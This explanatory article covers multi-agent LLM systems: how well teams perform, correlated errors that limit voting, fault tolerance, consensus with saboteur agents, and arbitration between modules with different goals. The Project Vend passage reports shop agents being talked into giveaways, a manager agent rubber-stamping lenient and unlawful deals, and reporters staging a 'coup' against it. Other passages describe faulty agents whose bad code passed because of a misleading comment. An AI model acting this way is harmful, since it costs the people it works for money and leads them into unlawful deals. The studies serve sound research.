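Peng and colleagues tried 15 settings on five sets of questions, one of which they used twice with different earlier practice. All the agents ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model from 2025. A setting between the extremes had the highest average accuracy in five of the six cases:

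| Questions | Fully centralised (d = 0) | Best setting in between | Fully AgentNet (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 21.7% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 61.9% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (14 subjects), after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
| RBench-T (graduate-level subjects) | 55.8% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
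| SMFR (questions about two investors) | 24.3% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

Thirteen of the 15 settings lie between the extremes. If all 15 were equally good, one of those 13 would come first by chance in an average of 5.2 of the six cases, so the five cases in which one did come first are no evidence that mixtures are better.

The sizes of the gaps are more informative. On RBench-T, for example, all 13 intermediate settings beat both extremes, and even the weakest did so by more than seven percentage points, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

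But the gain doesn't seem to come from mixing the two systems. The best setting on SMFR was d = 0.0001, which sends almost every piece to the centralised system. The best setting on MMLU-Pro after practice on BBH was d = 0.5, which sends every piece to AgentNet. Raising d from 0 to 0.0001 hardly changes which system does the work, but it adds a coordinator that divides the questions first and combines the answers afterwards. With that change, accuracy on BBH rose from 21.7% to 75.0%.

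Peng and colleagues also say their results don't show that mixing causes the gains, and they suggest that dividing the task may contribute. Division doesn't always help, since the same small change slightly lowered accuracy on AIME. Every intermediate setting also keeps some central control, because one coordinator divides the task and combines the answers.

### What messages lose

A result from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, makes precise what a team can lose when its agents summarise their work for one another. Suppose X is the correct answer, D is the material a worker has read, and M is the report it writes using only D. Then

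I(X; M) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A report can't contain more information about the answer than the material behind it. By the imitation argument, an ideal single agent that reads all the material can therefore do at least as well as an orchestrator that reads only reports.

A fixed budget adds to the single agent's advantage. If a single agent and a team each have 12,000 tokens, and the team spends 3,000 on briefs and reports, its workers have 9,000 left for the task. The team does better only if those tokens are, on average, more than a third more productive than the single agent's.

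Dividing the work between agents with separate contexts could beat a single agent on the same budget, because real models, unlike ideal readers, use information less reliably as their context grows (context rot). The argument for a single agent is therefore strongest when the material fits easily into one context, and weakens as the context fills up.

### Design or access to information?

A comparison on equal budgets can still be unfair if the agents have different information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that this affects most published comparisons, and credit the point to Ao and colleagues. If a team with web search beats a single agent without it, the team may be better organised, or it may have found the answer online. When two systems differ in their design and also in their tools, retrieved documents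 or length of conversation, nobody can tell from the scores alone which difference mattered.

The same problem affects Dochkina's comparison of sequential and coordinated teams. It also affects the study by Kim and colleagues, who gave every design the same tools but let teams use them for more steps and so collect more evidence.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to remove the difference by using Claude Opus 4.6 in five designs with the same tools, the same form of instructions and the same limit on each reply. The agents estimated the probabilities of 100 events from a prediction market. All the outcomes became known after the model's training data ended, and the agents had no web search, so they could not look up the answers.

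The researchers had predicted how each design would affect the forecasts' calibration and how well they distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives every event the same average probability can be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless for telling which events are more likely. Three of the five predictions were correct, but no difference between two designs was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

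This experiment controls information better than computation, which varied with the design. It also doesn't let agents search, which excludes one of the main reasons for using a team: workers with separate contexts can search in different places and bring back different facts. A test with equal information can show whether discussion or supervision improves judgement, but a company choosing a research system also needs to know which system finds more information.

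### Which conditions favour which design

| Condition | Design it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each step depends on the one before | One agent | Large losses for every team on crafting, and little speed to gain |
| One agent already succeeds most of the time | One agent | Plausible, but the 45% figure is very uncertain |
| The parts are separate and someone must combine the results | An orchestrator with workers | Large gains, but mainly on one finance test with 50 questions |
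| The parts and their dependencies are known beforehand | Fixed assignment | Faster than self-organisation with all three models tested |
| Agents differ greatly in speed | Agents that choose tasks, or a controller that reassigns them | Shorter delays when agents chose, but slower work overall |
| The answer could be anywhere in a large search | A distributed team or an orchestrator | Small average gains, with a different winner for different models |

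The result in the last row depends heavily on the model. In the web research trial with newer models, the best team improved on a single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2, 38.9% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 41.2% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. The distributed team was best with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the centralised team was best with Gemini 3.0 Flash. These figures again compare one agent with the best of four teams, so they probably overstate the gain from a team chosen in advance. They still suggest that teams can help with this kind of work even when the models are better.

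The number of tools is a weaker guide. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams perform worse when a task involves many tools, but only one of their tests had more than seven. On that test, the office test with 16 tools, the distributed team did slightly better than a single agent.

The best team size is also unclear. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching about 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that in teams of more than three or four, each agent has too little budget to reason well. But when they varied team size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

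A team can save money by combining strong and weak models, as Cursor did with a strong planner and cheaper workers. Kim and colleagues found the opposite arrangement slightly better on web research. A weak Claude orchestrator with strong Claude workers scored 42%, while a strong orchestrator with weak workers scored 37%, and pairs of OpenAI and Google models showed the same pattern. Cursor's planner had to design a large program, so its mistakes could affect everything the workers wrote. In web research, the workers have to find the facts, and a better orchestrator can't make up for a page they misread.

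## How errors spread and what happens when a part fails

A system's average success rate doesn't show what happens when one part breaks. "Robust" can mean that the system survives a part that stops, a part that gives wrong output or a part that misleads the others, and each of these failures needs a different defence.

If the hospital robot's battery module crashes, the other modules can detect that its reports have stopped and send the robot to the charger. If the module's sensor drifts and it reports a charge of 30% when 12% remains, the reports keep arriving as usual, but another module could still catch the error by estimating the charge from the distance travelled. An attacker who controls the battery module could pick a false figure close enough to that estimate to pass the check, or send different figures to different modules.

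The three designs lead to different predictions:

| | A part stops | A part is wrong | A part misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | The controller can reassign a lost worker's job, but nothing works without the controller | The controller can compare reports, but its own mistakes reach every module | A dishonest worker can distort only its own reports, while an attacker who captures the controller commands everything |
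| Distributed | The others can carry on if they have the missing part's skills and information | A mistake can pass from module to module until one of them checks it | One member can give the others conflicting information, and no controller settles who is right |
| Hierarchical | Lower layers can keep the system safe for a while without new goals | Lower layers correct small errors but carry out a mistaken goal | A false report from below can mislead every layer above |

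Distributed control should help most when a part fails, but removing the central controller doesn't add backups for the other modules. The robot has only one perception module, so if that module crashes, the robot can't perceive its surroundings under any design. Engineers can also give a central controller a standby copy, but the two copies must then agree on which is in charge, and they can't always do so reliably.

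### Errors in a chain

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a task needs 20 independent steps to succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that drops to 36%. This applies to one agent as much as to several, but a team adds handovers, which can also go wrong. Ten handovers that each succeed 99% of the time would lower the 82% to 74%.

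Checks help a great deal. If a checker catches 80% of the mistakes and someone corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the whole chain succeeds 96% of the time. If the checker catches only 20%, the chain succeeds 85% of the time. A checker that tends to miss the same things as the module it checks will be closer to the 20% case.

### Why votes help less than expected

Majority voting is another defence against a part that is wrong. If three modules are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

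0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If all three modules are wrong on the same questions, the majority is right only 90% of the time, so the two extra modules do not improve accuracy.

Copies of one language model are close to this second case because they have the same parameters and were trained on the same text. A random element makes their answers vary, but if the model gives a wrong answer a high probability, most copies will produce it. Voting can therefore correct occasional errors but not an error that all the copies share.

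A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes it possible to put a number on this. For N voters that are each right with probability p, and whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the share that are right is

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p)/N. By this measure, N correlated voters are worth only

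N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 even a million voters are worth no more than two.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much shared errors limit the benefit of averaging, using 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. For a typical model, 30 answers to the same question were worth about 1.08 independent ones. Averaging removed the random differences between a model's answers, which were almost uncorrelated, but these were tiny compared with the error that all of its answers shared. When the 30 answers came from different models, they were worth only 1.65 independent ones.

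Larger models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models. The study predates the strongest current models, but the trend with accuracy gives little reason to expect their errors to be more independent.

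In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would be right 95% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

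Adding voters can't remove this kind of error. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the lowest error rate that a majority vote can approach, under a simple model in which one shared factor links the voters:

lowest error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Here α is each voter's error rate, ρ is the strength of the shared factor, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. For voters that are each wrong 10% of the time, this gives:

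| Strength of shared factor (ρ) | Error with unlimited voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% |
| 0.9 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 10% |

Three independent voters are wrong 2.8% of the time, so at ρ = 0.5 no number of voters can match them.

A committee can do somewhat better by changing how many votes it requires. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on whether to accept or reject a case. Choosing the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is reduced their measure of loss from 60.25 under simple majority to 52.50. A hospital could similarly require a unanimous vote to release a dangerous medicine and accept more delays.

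### A manager with the same blind spots

Shared errors also weaken supervision. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when one model grades another, it gives credit for wrong answers that it would also have produced. A manager built from the same model as its subordinate could approve bad decisions for the same reason.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the company ran in its offices with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. An agent called Claudius ordered the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase it lost money, partly because staff kept talking it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Both agents used the same model, at first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.

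Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it denied. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each gave up all the revenue from a sale. The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager.

In one case, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and its manager, Seymour Cash, called the price lock "brilliant". A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and the agents cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about the law. The manager also encouraged distraction when it should have stopped it, as the two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

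Anthropic had more success requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer. This brought in facts from outside the model, which a second copy of the model couldn't do. A separate agent for custom clothing also worked well, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

The manager was no better protected against deliberate deception. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the shop, they persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and staged a "boardroom coup" against its manager, by their account in To Vima. Project Vend is a single case in which many changes were made at once, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Andon Labs has kept the basic arrangement, and Fortune (2026) reports that each of the company's newer businesses has a lead agent over others that handle purchasing,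 customers and logistics.

### What goes wrong in agent teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies common failures in traces, or records of complete runs, from seven frameworks for agent teams. Six experts studied 150 traces and agreed on a list of 14 failures, called MAST. Their labels had a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then used MAST's definitions to label 1,642 traces.

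| Class | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent's action doesn't match its stated reasoning |
| Checking the result | 23.5% | The team accepts a faulty answer |

The most common failures were repeated steps (15.7%), actions that didn't match the reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when the task was finished (12.4%). All three can also happen to an agent working alone, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the failures came from using a team.

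Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, a framework whose agents play roles in a software company. Clearer instructions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a new structure that let work return to earlier agents raised it to 40.6%. These percentages are consistent with 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so chance could account for part of the gain. The traces come from models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models may fail in other ways.

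The kinds of failure that occur also depend on how the agents are connected. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Repeating a finished step, the most common failure in MAST, doesn't arise in that setting because it requires a shared process. Other failures occur instead, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has a useful ability.

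### One faulty agent in three structures

MAST classifies failures after they happen, whereas Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) caused them deliberately in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent unreliable in each of six existing systems that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, without warning the other agents. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes. The other intercepted its messages and put errors into a share of the lines or sentences, 20% by default.

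The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging text, all scored from 0 to 100:

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent receives work from agents that can also talk to each other | 5.5 |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 |
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 |

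The order was the same with both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the hierarchical system's loss is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives both 12.1% and 9.2% without explaining the difference.

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to the higher-level agent, which sees several attempts at the same task and can reject a bad one. One of their two hierarchical systems has two debaters and a judge. Under the definitions used here, this arrangement is closer to central control with spare workers than to layers that run at different speeds. The comparison also may not be quite even, because the flat and chain groups each included a system that did only programming, the task that faults damaged most, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks.

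The same arrangement is vulnerable to faults in the agents that give instructions. Scores fell further when the researchers put the fault in one of these agents than when they put it in an agent that followed instructions. In MetaGPT, one of the chains, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty programmer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager.

Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones and sometimes helped, because another agent would ask for a correction and the faulty agent would fix older mistakes at the same time. But all six systems could accept faulty code if it included a misleading comment that someone had fixed the bug.

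Huang and colleagues found two remedies that worked well. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that corrected messages passing between agents. In one chain of three agents, rewriting the programmer's instructions had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0. The agents could often catch one another's mistakes but hadn't been asked to. But the researchers had planted these errors in a model that could otherwise do the task, so the result doesn't show that an inspector would catch errors it would make itself.

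A larger test gave a very different ranking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, left the agents intact but dropped, delayed or corrupted their messages. Over more than 29,000 runs with three model configurations, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time under these faults, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from the last stage, when one agent sends its evidence to another that makes or checks the final decision. When that message was lost, flat teams did about 66 percentage points better than the others, because the deciding agent could get the evidence by another route. When messages were lost at earlier stages, the structures did about equally well. Teams did not recover when the same fault affected every route.

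The two results are compatible, though this experiment wasn't a replication of the earlier one. In each case, the best structure gave the deciding agent a second source, either another worker's attempt or another path to the evidence. Neither a flat nor a hierarchical structure guarantees a second source. Zhou and colleagues also found that moving to a flat structure rescued between 19.3% and 27.0% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%.

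About a fifth of the failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. For messages that arrived with part of their content missing, the figure was 76.2%, which suggests that partial loss is harder to detect than the loss of a whole message.

Other studies in 2026 also found that a system's structure affects how well it withstands faults. *ResMAS* (2026) made agents fail at random and found that teams with more agents and more communication links withstood this better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the MAS-FIRE experiment, in which designs that sent work back for correction neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a one-way chain collapse, and stronger models weren't always more robust.

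### Limits on agreement

Spare modules help only if the system can settle on one decision. This is hardest when a member misleads the others.

Suppose robots A, B and C must either all go or all wait, and A gives the order. B receives "go" from A, but C reports that A told it to wait. B cannot tell whether C is lying or A sent two different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If C is lying, B has to follow A and go, so B must also go when A is lying. But when A is lying, C faces the same problem and has to follow the order it received and wait. No rule can therefore prevent the two honest robots from doing different things when A lies.

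A fourth robot solves the problem. The three that receive A's orders tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If A lied, all three have the same list of orders and reach the same decision. If one of the three lied, the other two still have a majority for A's real order.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved the general rule in 1980. With B members that may behave in any way at all, guaranteed agreement requires a total of

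N ≥ 3B + 1

members. Engineers call such faults *Byzantine*, after a later paper by the same researchers about generals who besiege a city and may include traitors. The rule assumes that messages arrive on time and that every member can reach every other directly. In a sparser network, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, give a further condition: it must take the removal of more than 2B members to cut the network in two.

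Digital signatures can get around the limit. If A signs its orders, C can't misreport them, and if A signs two different orders, B and C can prove it by showing each other the signed copies. It also helps if members can only send the same message to everyone, because A then can't give B and C different orders.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages may take any length of time to arrive, no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement when even one member may crash. The other members cannot tell whether a silent member has crashed or its message is late. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they carry on without it, its late message could support a different decision.

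Agreement is still possible in practice despite this result. If messages usually arrive within some limit, members can treat a longer silence as a crash. A well-designed procedure never lets them reach two different decisions, even when that guess is wrong, and makes progress whenever the network is working normally. Procedures that make suitable random choices can also finish with probability 1, though nobody can predict how long they will take. Carlini's coding agents avoided the problem by relying on shared software that accepted only one claim to each task, which works as long as that software doesn't fail.

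### Do language-model agents reach agreement?

These theorems establish when a suitable procedure exists, but agents that simply discuss a question may not follow one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with its own number and had no reason to prefer any result. In every round, all the agents published a number with a short justification and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if all the honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

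Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no faulty agents succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failed runs reached the limit of 50 rounds without a decision.

Neither classical limit explains this, because every message arrived on time and no agent was faulty. A few lines of ordinary code would have solved the problem in one round by making every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

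In groups with no saboteurs, merely warning the agents that some might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding real saboteurs to eight honest agents reduced success further, mostly by preventing the group from reaching any decision. The honest agents rarely settled on a wrong number.

Anand and Pappas gave a similar task to 15 honest agents that used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model. The classical rule allows up to seven saboteurs here, since that would make 22 agents in total, which is 3 × 7 + 1. But in one set of ten runs per setting, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs with no saboteurs, 10% with two and 30% with four. Ten runs are too few to establish the exact rates, but agreement was clearly unreliable even with fewer saboteurs than the rule allows.

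The researchers then added a filter from classical control theory. Before each agent chose its next number, ordinary code removed the B lowest and B highest proposals. If four agents propose 20, 21, 23 and 50 and one of them may be a saboteur, the filter leaves 21 and 23. Agreement rose to about 100%. It also reached 100% with no saboteurs when the filter removed six numbers from each end, because the remaining proposals were close together.

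The saboteurs in this test had instructions to push towards 0 or 50, the values that the filter removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could stay within the honest range. The filter also works only on proposals that can be sorted from low to high, so it can't yet be applied to a choice between plans. Both experiments used small models, and much stronger ones are available. But a designer who needs agreement on a number can already leave that step to ordinary code.

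## Can modules with different goals act as one agent?

Unlike the honest agents in those consensus tests, which had no reason to prefer one number to another, modules with different jobs usually have preferences. These can clash even when every module works perfectly and shares all its information. The system's behaviour then depends on its arbitration rule, and some rules make the system incoherent even though each module is consistent.

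### Four rules for one decision

Suppose the hospital robot is in the blocked corridor, and three of its modules score its options from 0 to 100. The route planner scores shorter trips higher.

| | Wait | Take the detour | Return to the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| Deliveries | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Route planner | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 100 | 100 |

A designer could give the modules a fixed order of priority, as Brooks did with the layers of his robots. If the battery module comes first, the robot returns to the charger. This rule is fast and predictable, but it ignores how much each module gains or loses. The battery module gains only 10 points over waiting, while the deliveries module loses 80.

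Under a winner-takes-all rule, the module that gives the highest single score determines the action. The deliveries module gives the detour 90, so the robot takes it and is stranded afterwards. The same module scored waiting only 10 points lower, but the rule ignores second choices.

A majority vote sends the robot to the charger because two of the three modules rank it first, even though their preference is slight and the third module's preference for another option is very strong. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which lets several ethical theories vote inside one learning program, reports the same lack of compromise and insensitivity to stakes in one of its voting methods.

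If the robot adds up the scores, as its auction did with penalties, it waits, because two modules score waiting as acceptable and none scores it as terrible. This rule needs a common scale, and it can fail if the scores are based on false assumptions about what the robot will do next.

### Votes that go in a circle

Majority voting can also fail to produce any stable answer. Suppose the modules rank three actions like this:

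- Battery: A, B, C
- Deliveries: B, C, A
- Route planner: C, A, B

Two modules prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever action the robot chooses, a majority prefers another one. If the robot votes on two actions and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
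| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

Whoever sets the order can get any of the three results without changing any preferences. A robot that keeps comparing its current plan with an alternative could do even worse, swapping A for C, C for B and B for A, and using up charge with each change.

No set of scores can describe such a system, since A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind. It also proves that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a designer can look for cycles by checking three options at a time.

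If three modules ranked three actions at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. Real rankings aren't random, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no better way of combining rankings can avoid such trouble entirely. His theorem concerns rules that take every module's ranking, whatever it is, and produce one ranking for the whole system. It makes three demands:

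- If every module ranks A above B, the system does too.
- The system's order of A and B depends only on how the modules rank those two, not on where they put C.
- The system's ranking contains no cycles.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) states that any rule that meets all three demands with three or more options must be dictatorial, meaning that one module's preferences prevail whatever the others prefer. Fixed priority meets the demands in this way.

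Learned modules can report numbers as well as rankings, which might seem to avoid the problem. In 2006, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas showed that it remains if the numbers aren't comparable. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list the five properties that no arbitration rule can combine when there are at least three actions:

1. It works with any set of modules.
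2. If every module prefers the same action, it chooses that action.
3. Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
4. No module always gets its way.
5. Its choice stays the same if a designer rescales one module's values.

The fifth property means that multiplying the battery module's values by ten must never change the choice. The arbiter (the controller that applies the rule) therefore can't use those values to judge whether charging matters more than delivering, which is the information the numbers were supposed to add.

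When all the rewards share a scale, there is no reason to require that rescaling one module's values leave the choice unchanged. If the hospital measures every loss in minutes of staff time, for example, multiplying the battery module's values by ten overstates the staff time lost to a flat battery, so the choice should change. With a shared scale, adding the modules' values satisfies the other four properties.

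*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) discusses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports adding the modules' values together. Suppose that each module and the system as a whole handle risk consistently, and that the system is indifferent between two options whenever all its modules are. The system's values must then be a weighted sum of the modules' values. This excludes some attractive rules, such as choosing whatever is best for the worst-off module. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a designer still has to decide how many late medicines are as bad as one stranded robot.

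### Attempts to do without a common scale

One shortcut is to stretch or shrink every module's values so that they run from 0 to 1. Suppose the battery module gives delivering, waiting and charging values of 0, 4 and 10, while the deliveries module gives them 10, 8 and 0. After rescaling, waiting has the highest total:

| | Deliver | Wait | Charge | Drive down the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total with three options | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 | – |
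| Total with four options | 1.90 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 0 |

The second row adds an option that neither module would choose, driving down the stairs, which has a value of −90 for the battery module and 0 for the deliveries module. This makes the battery module's range so wide that its other preferences shrink to almost nothing. As a result, the robot delivers instead of waiting.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes the same fault in a method that equalises the variance of the values instead of their range. The designer could delete options that every module dislikes, but the problem would return if one minor module favoured the stairs.

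Simpkins and Isbell train an arbiter instead. In their simulation, a rabbit on a grid of 25 squares has one module for finding food and one for avoiding a wolf. Adding the modules' values worked well when their rewards were comparable. When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, as might happen if another team had written it, the rabbit's score settled at a lower level.

Their arbiter learns from its own reward which module should choose the next move, without comparing the modules' values. It lets the wolf module decide if the wolf is close and the food module decide otherwise. The rescaling didn't lower this version's score. However, the researchers also used the arbiter's reward to judge the results, which favours this method. In a real system, someone has to write that reward and so decide the trade-off between food and safety, which the modules leave open. The arbiter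 also follows one module at a time, so it can miss a compromise that no module ranks first.

### The robot that never moves

Adding up the modules' values may not give sensible totals, even if the values share a common scale. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), each module learns the value of every action for its own goal, and an arbiter chooses the action with the highest total. How the modules learn those values is critical to whether the totals are sensible.

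Suppose the robot stands between a charger, worth 10 to the battery module, and a delivery, worth 10 to the deliveries module. Either one ends the episode, so the robot can't do both. It can also wait, and each step of delay multiplies a later reward by 0.9. If each module assumes that the robot will follow its preference at the next step, both give waiting a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9:

| Action | Battery | Deliveries | Sum | True value |
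|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Make the delivery | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 | At most 9 |

The arbiter chooses to wait. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and the robot never moves. The sum for waiting counts both rewards, although the robot can collect only one. In general,

Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s for module i. The left side lets every module have its own best action, while the right side makes them share one. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for all the modules at once, so disagreement makes the future look better than it is.

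Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this happens. For rewards r₁ and r₂ and a discount of γ, the robot waits forever if

γ(r₁ + r₂) > max(r₁, r₂)

The two goals don't have to be equally valuable for this to happen. If the delivery were worth only 2, waiting would still score 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 against 10 for going to the charger, so a minor goal can stop the robot from pursuing a major one. Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't help, because waiting scores higher than every other action.

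The same fault appeared in a game resembling Pac-Man, in which Laroche and colleagues gave each possible fruit position its own module. With a discount factor of 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, distant rewards counted for so little that the character headed for nearby fruit, and it played almost perfectly. But a low discount factor also hides distant goals, and this version did worse when the researchers added random noise to the rewards.

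The system can't get stuck in this way if no action is worse for any module than a wasted turn. This can be true when a computer schedules separate jobs, because work on one job only delays the others. It usually isn't true of a moving robot, which gets further from one place as it approaches another.

### Values learned from the arbiter's choices

The remedy is to make each module learn from what the arbiter actually does next. If the system takes an action that leads to situation s′, a module that assumes it will get its way uses the target

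rᵢ + γ · maxₐ Qᵢ(s′, a)

where rᵢ is the module's own reward. Under the learning method called Sarsa, it uses

rᵢ + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a*)

where a* is the arbiter's next action. All the modules now base their values on the same future, so the values can be added without counting rewards the robot won't get.

Suppose both modules in the example start with the mistaken value of 9 for waiting. The arbiter chooses to wait, and Sarsa multiplies both values by 0.9 because the next action is also to wait. The sum for waiting falls from 18 to 16.2, then 14.6, and reaches about 9.6 after six updates. Moving then scores higher than waiting, so the robot moves. If it chooses the charger, the deliveries module learns that waiting also leads to the charger, which is worth nothing to that module. The sum for waiting settles at the correct value, 9 + 0 = 9.

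Russell and Zimdars report that the system reaches the best policy when every module uses Sarsa, but a worse one when each module learns as if it alone chose the system's actions. As with Dietterich's subtasks, a module can solve its own task correctly and still make the whole system perform badly.

The guarantee holds only if each module receives the arbiter's choices and all the modules use a common scale. In Laroche and colleagues' version of the proof, every module must also observe the full situation, because the arbiter's next action may otherwise depend on something a module can't observe. For example, the battery module can't predict whether the robot will go to the charger if that depends on how urgent the medicine is.

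One of the main reasons for having modules is that each can learn about a small part of the problem, and giving every module all the information removes this advantage. Partial information may be good enough in practice. In Laroche and colleagues' game, each module received only the character's position and whether its own fruit was present. They had no guarantee for this setup, but learning settled on a near-optimal policy every time.

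A module's values also depend on the other modules. If engineers add a cleaning module, the arbiter will start making different choices, and the battery and deliveries modules will have to relearn their values.

### Conflict inside a single controller

Replacing the modules with one controller doesn't remove these problems, because one controller can have several goals too. Suppose it judges plans on speed, charge and safety, and prefers whichever plan is better on two of the three. If the plans rank A, B, C on speed; B, C, A on charge; and C, A, B on safety, the controller has the same circular preferences as the three modules. This method of comparing plans causes the problem, whether it is used by one controller or several modules.

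Perfect consistency may not be necessary either. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes coherence as switching to a better strategy for one's goals after becoming aware of it. People often fail to do this, but most still cope reasonably well.

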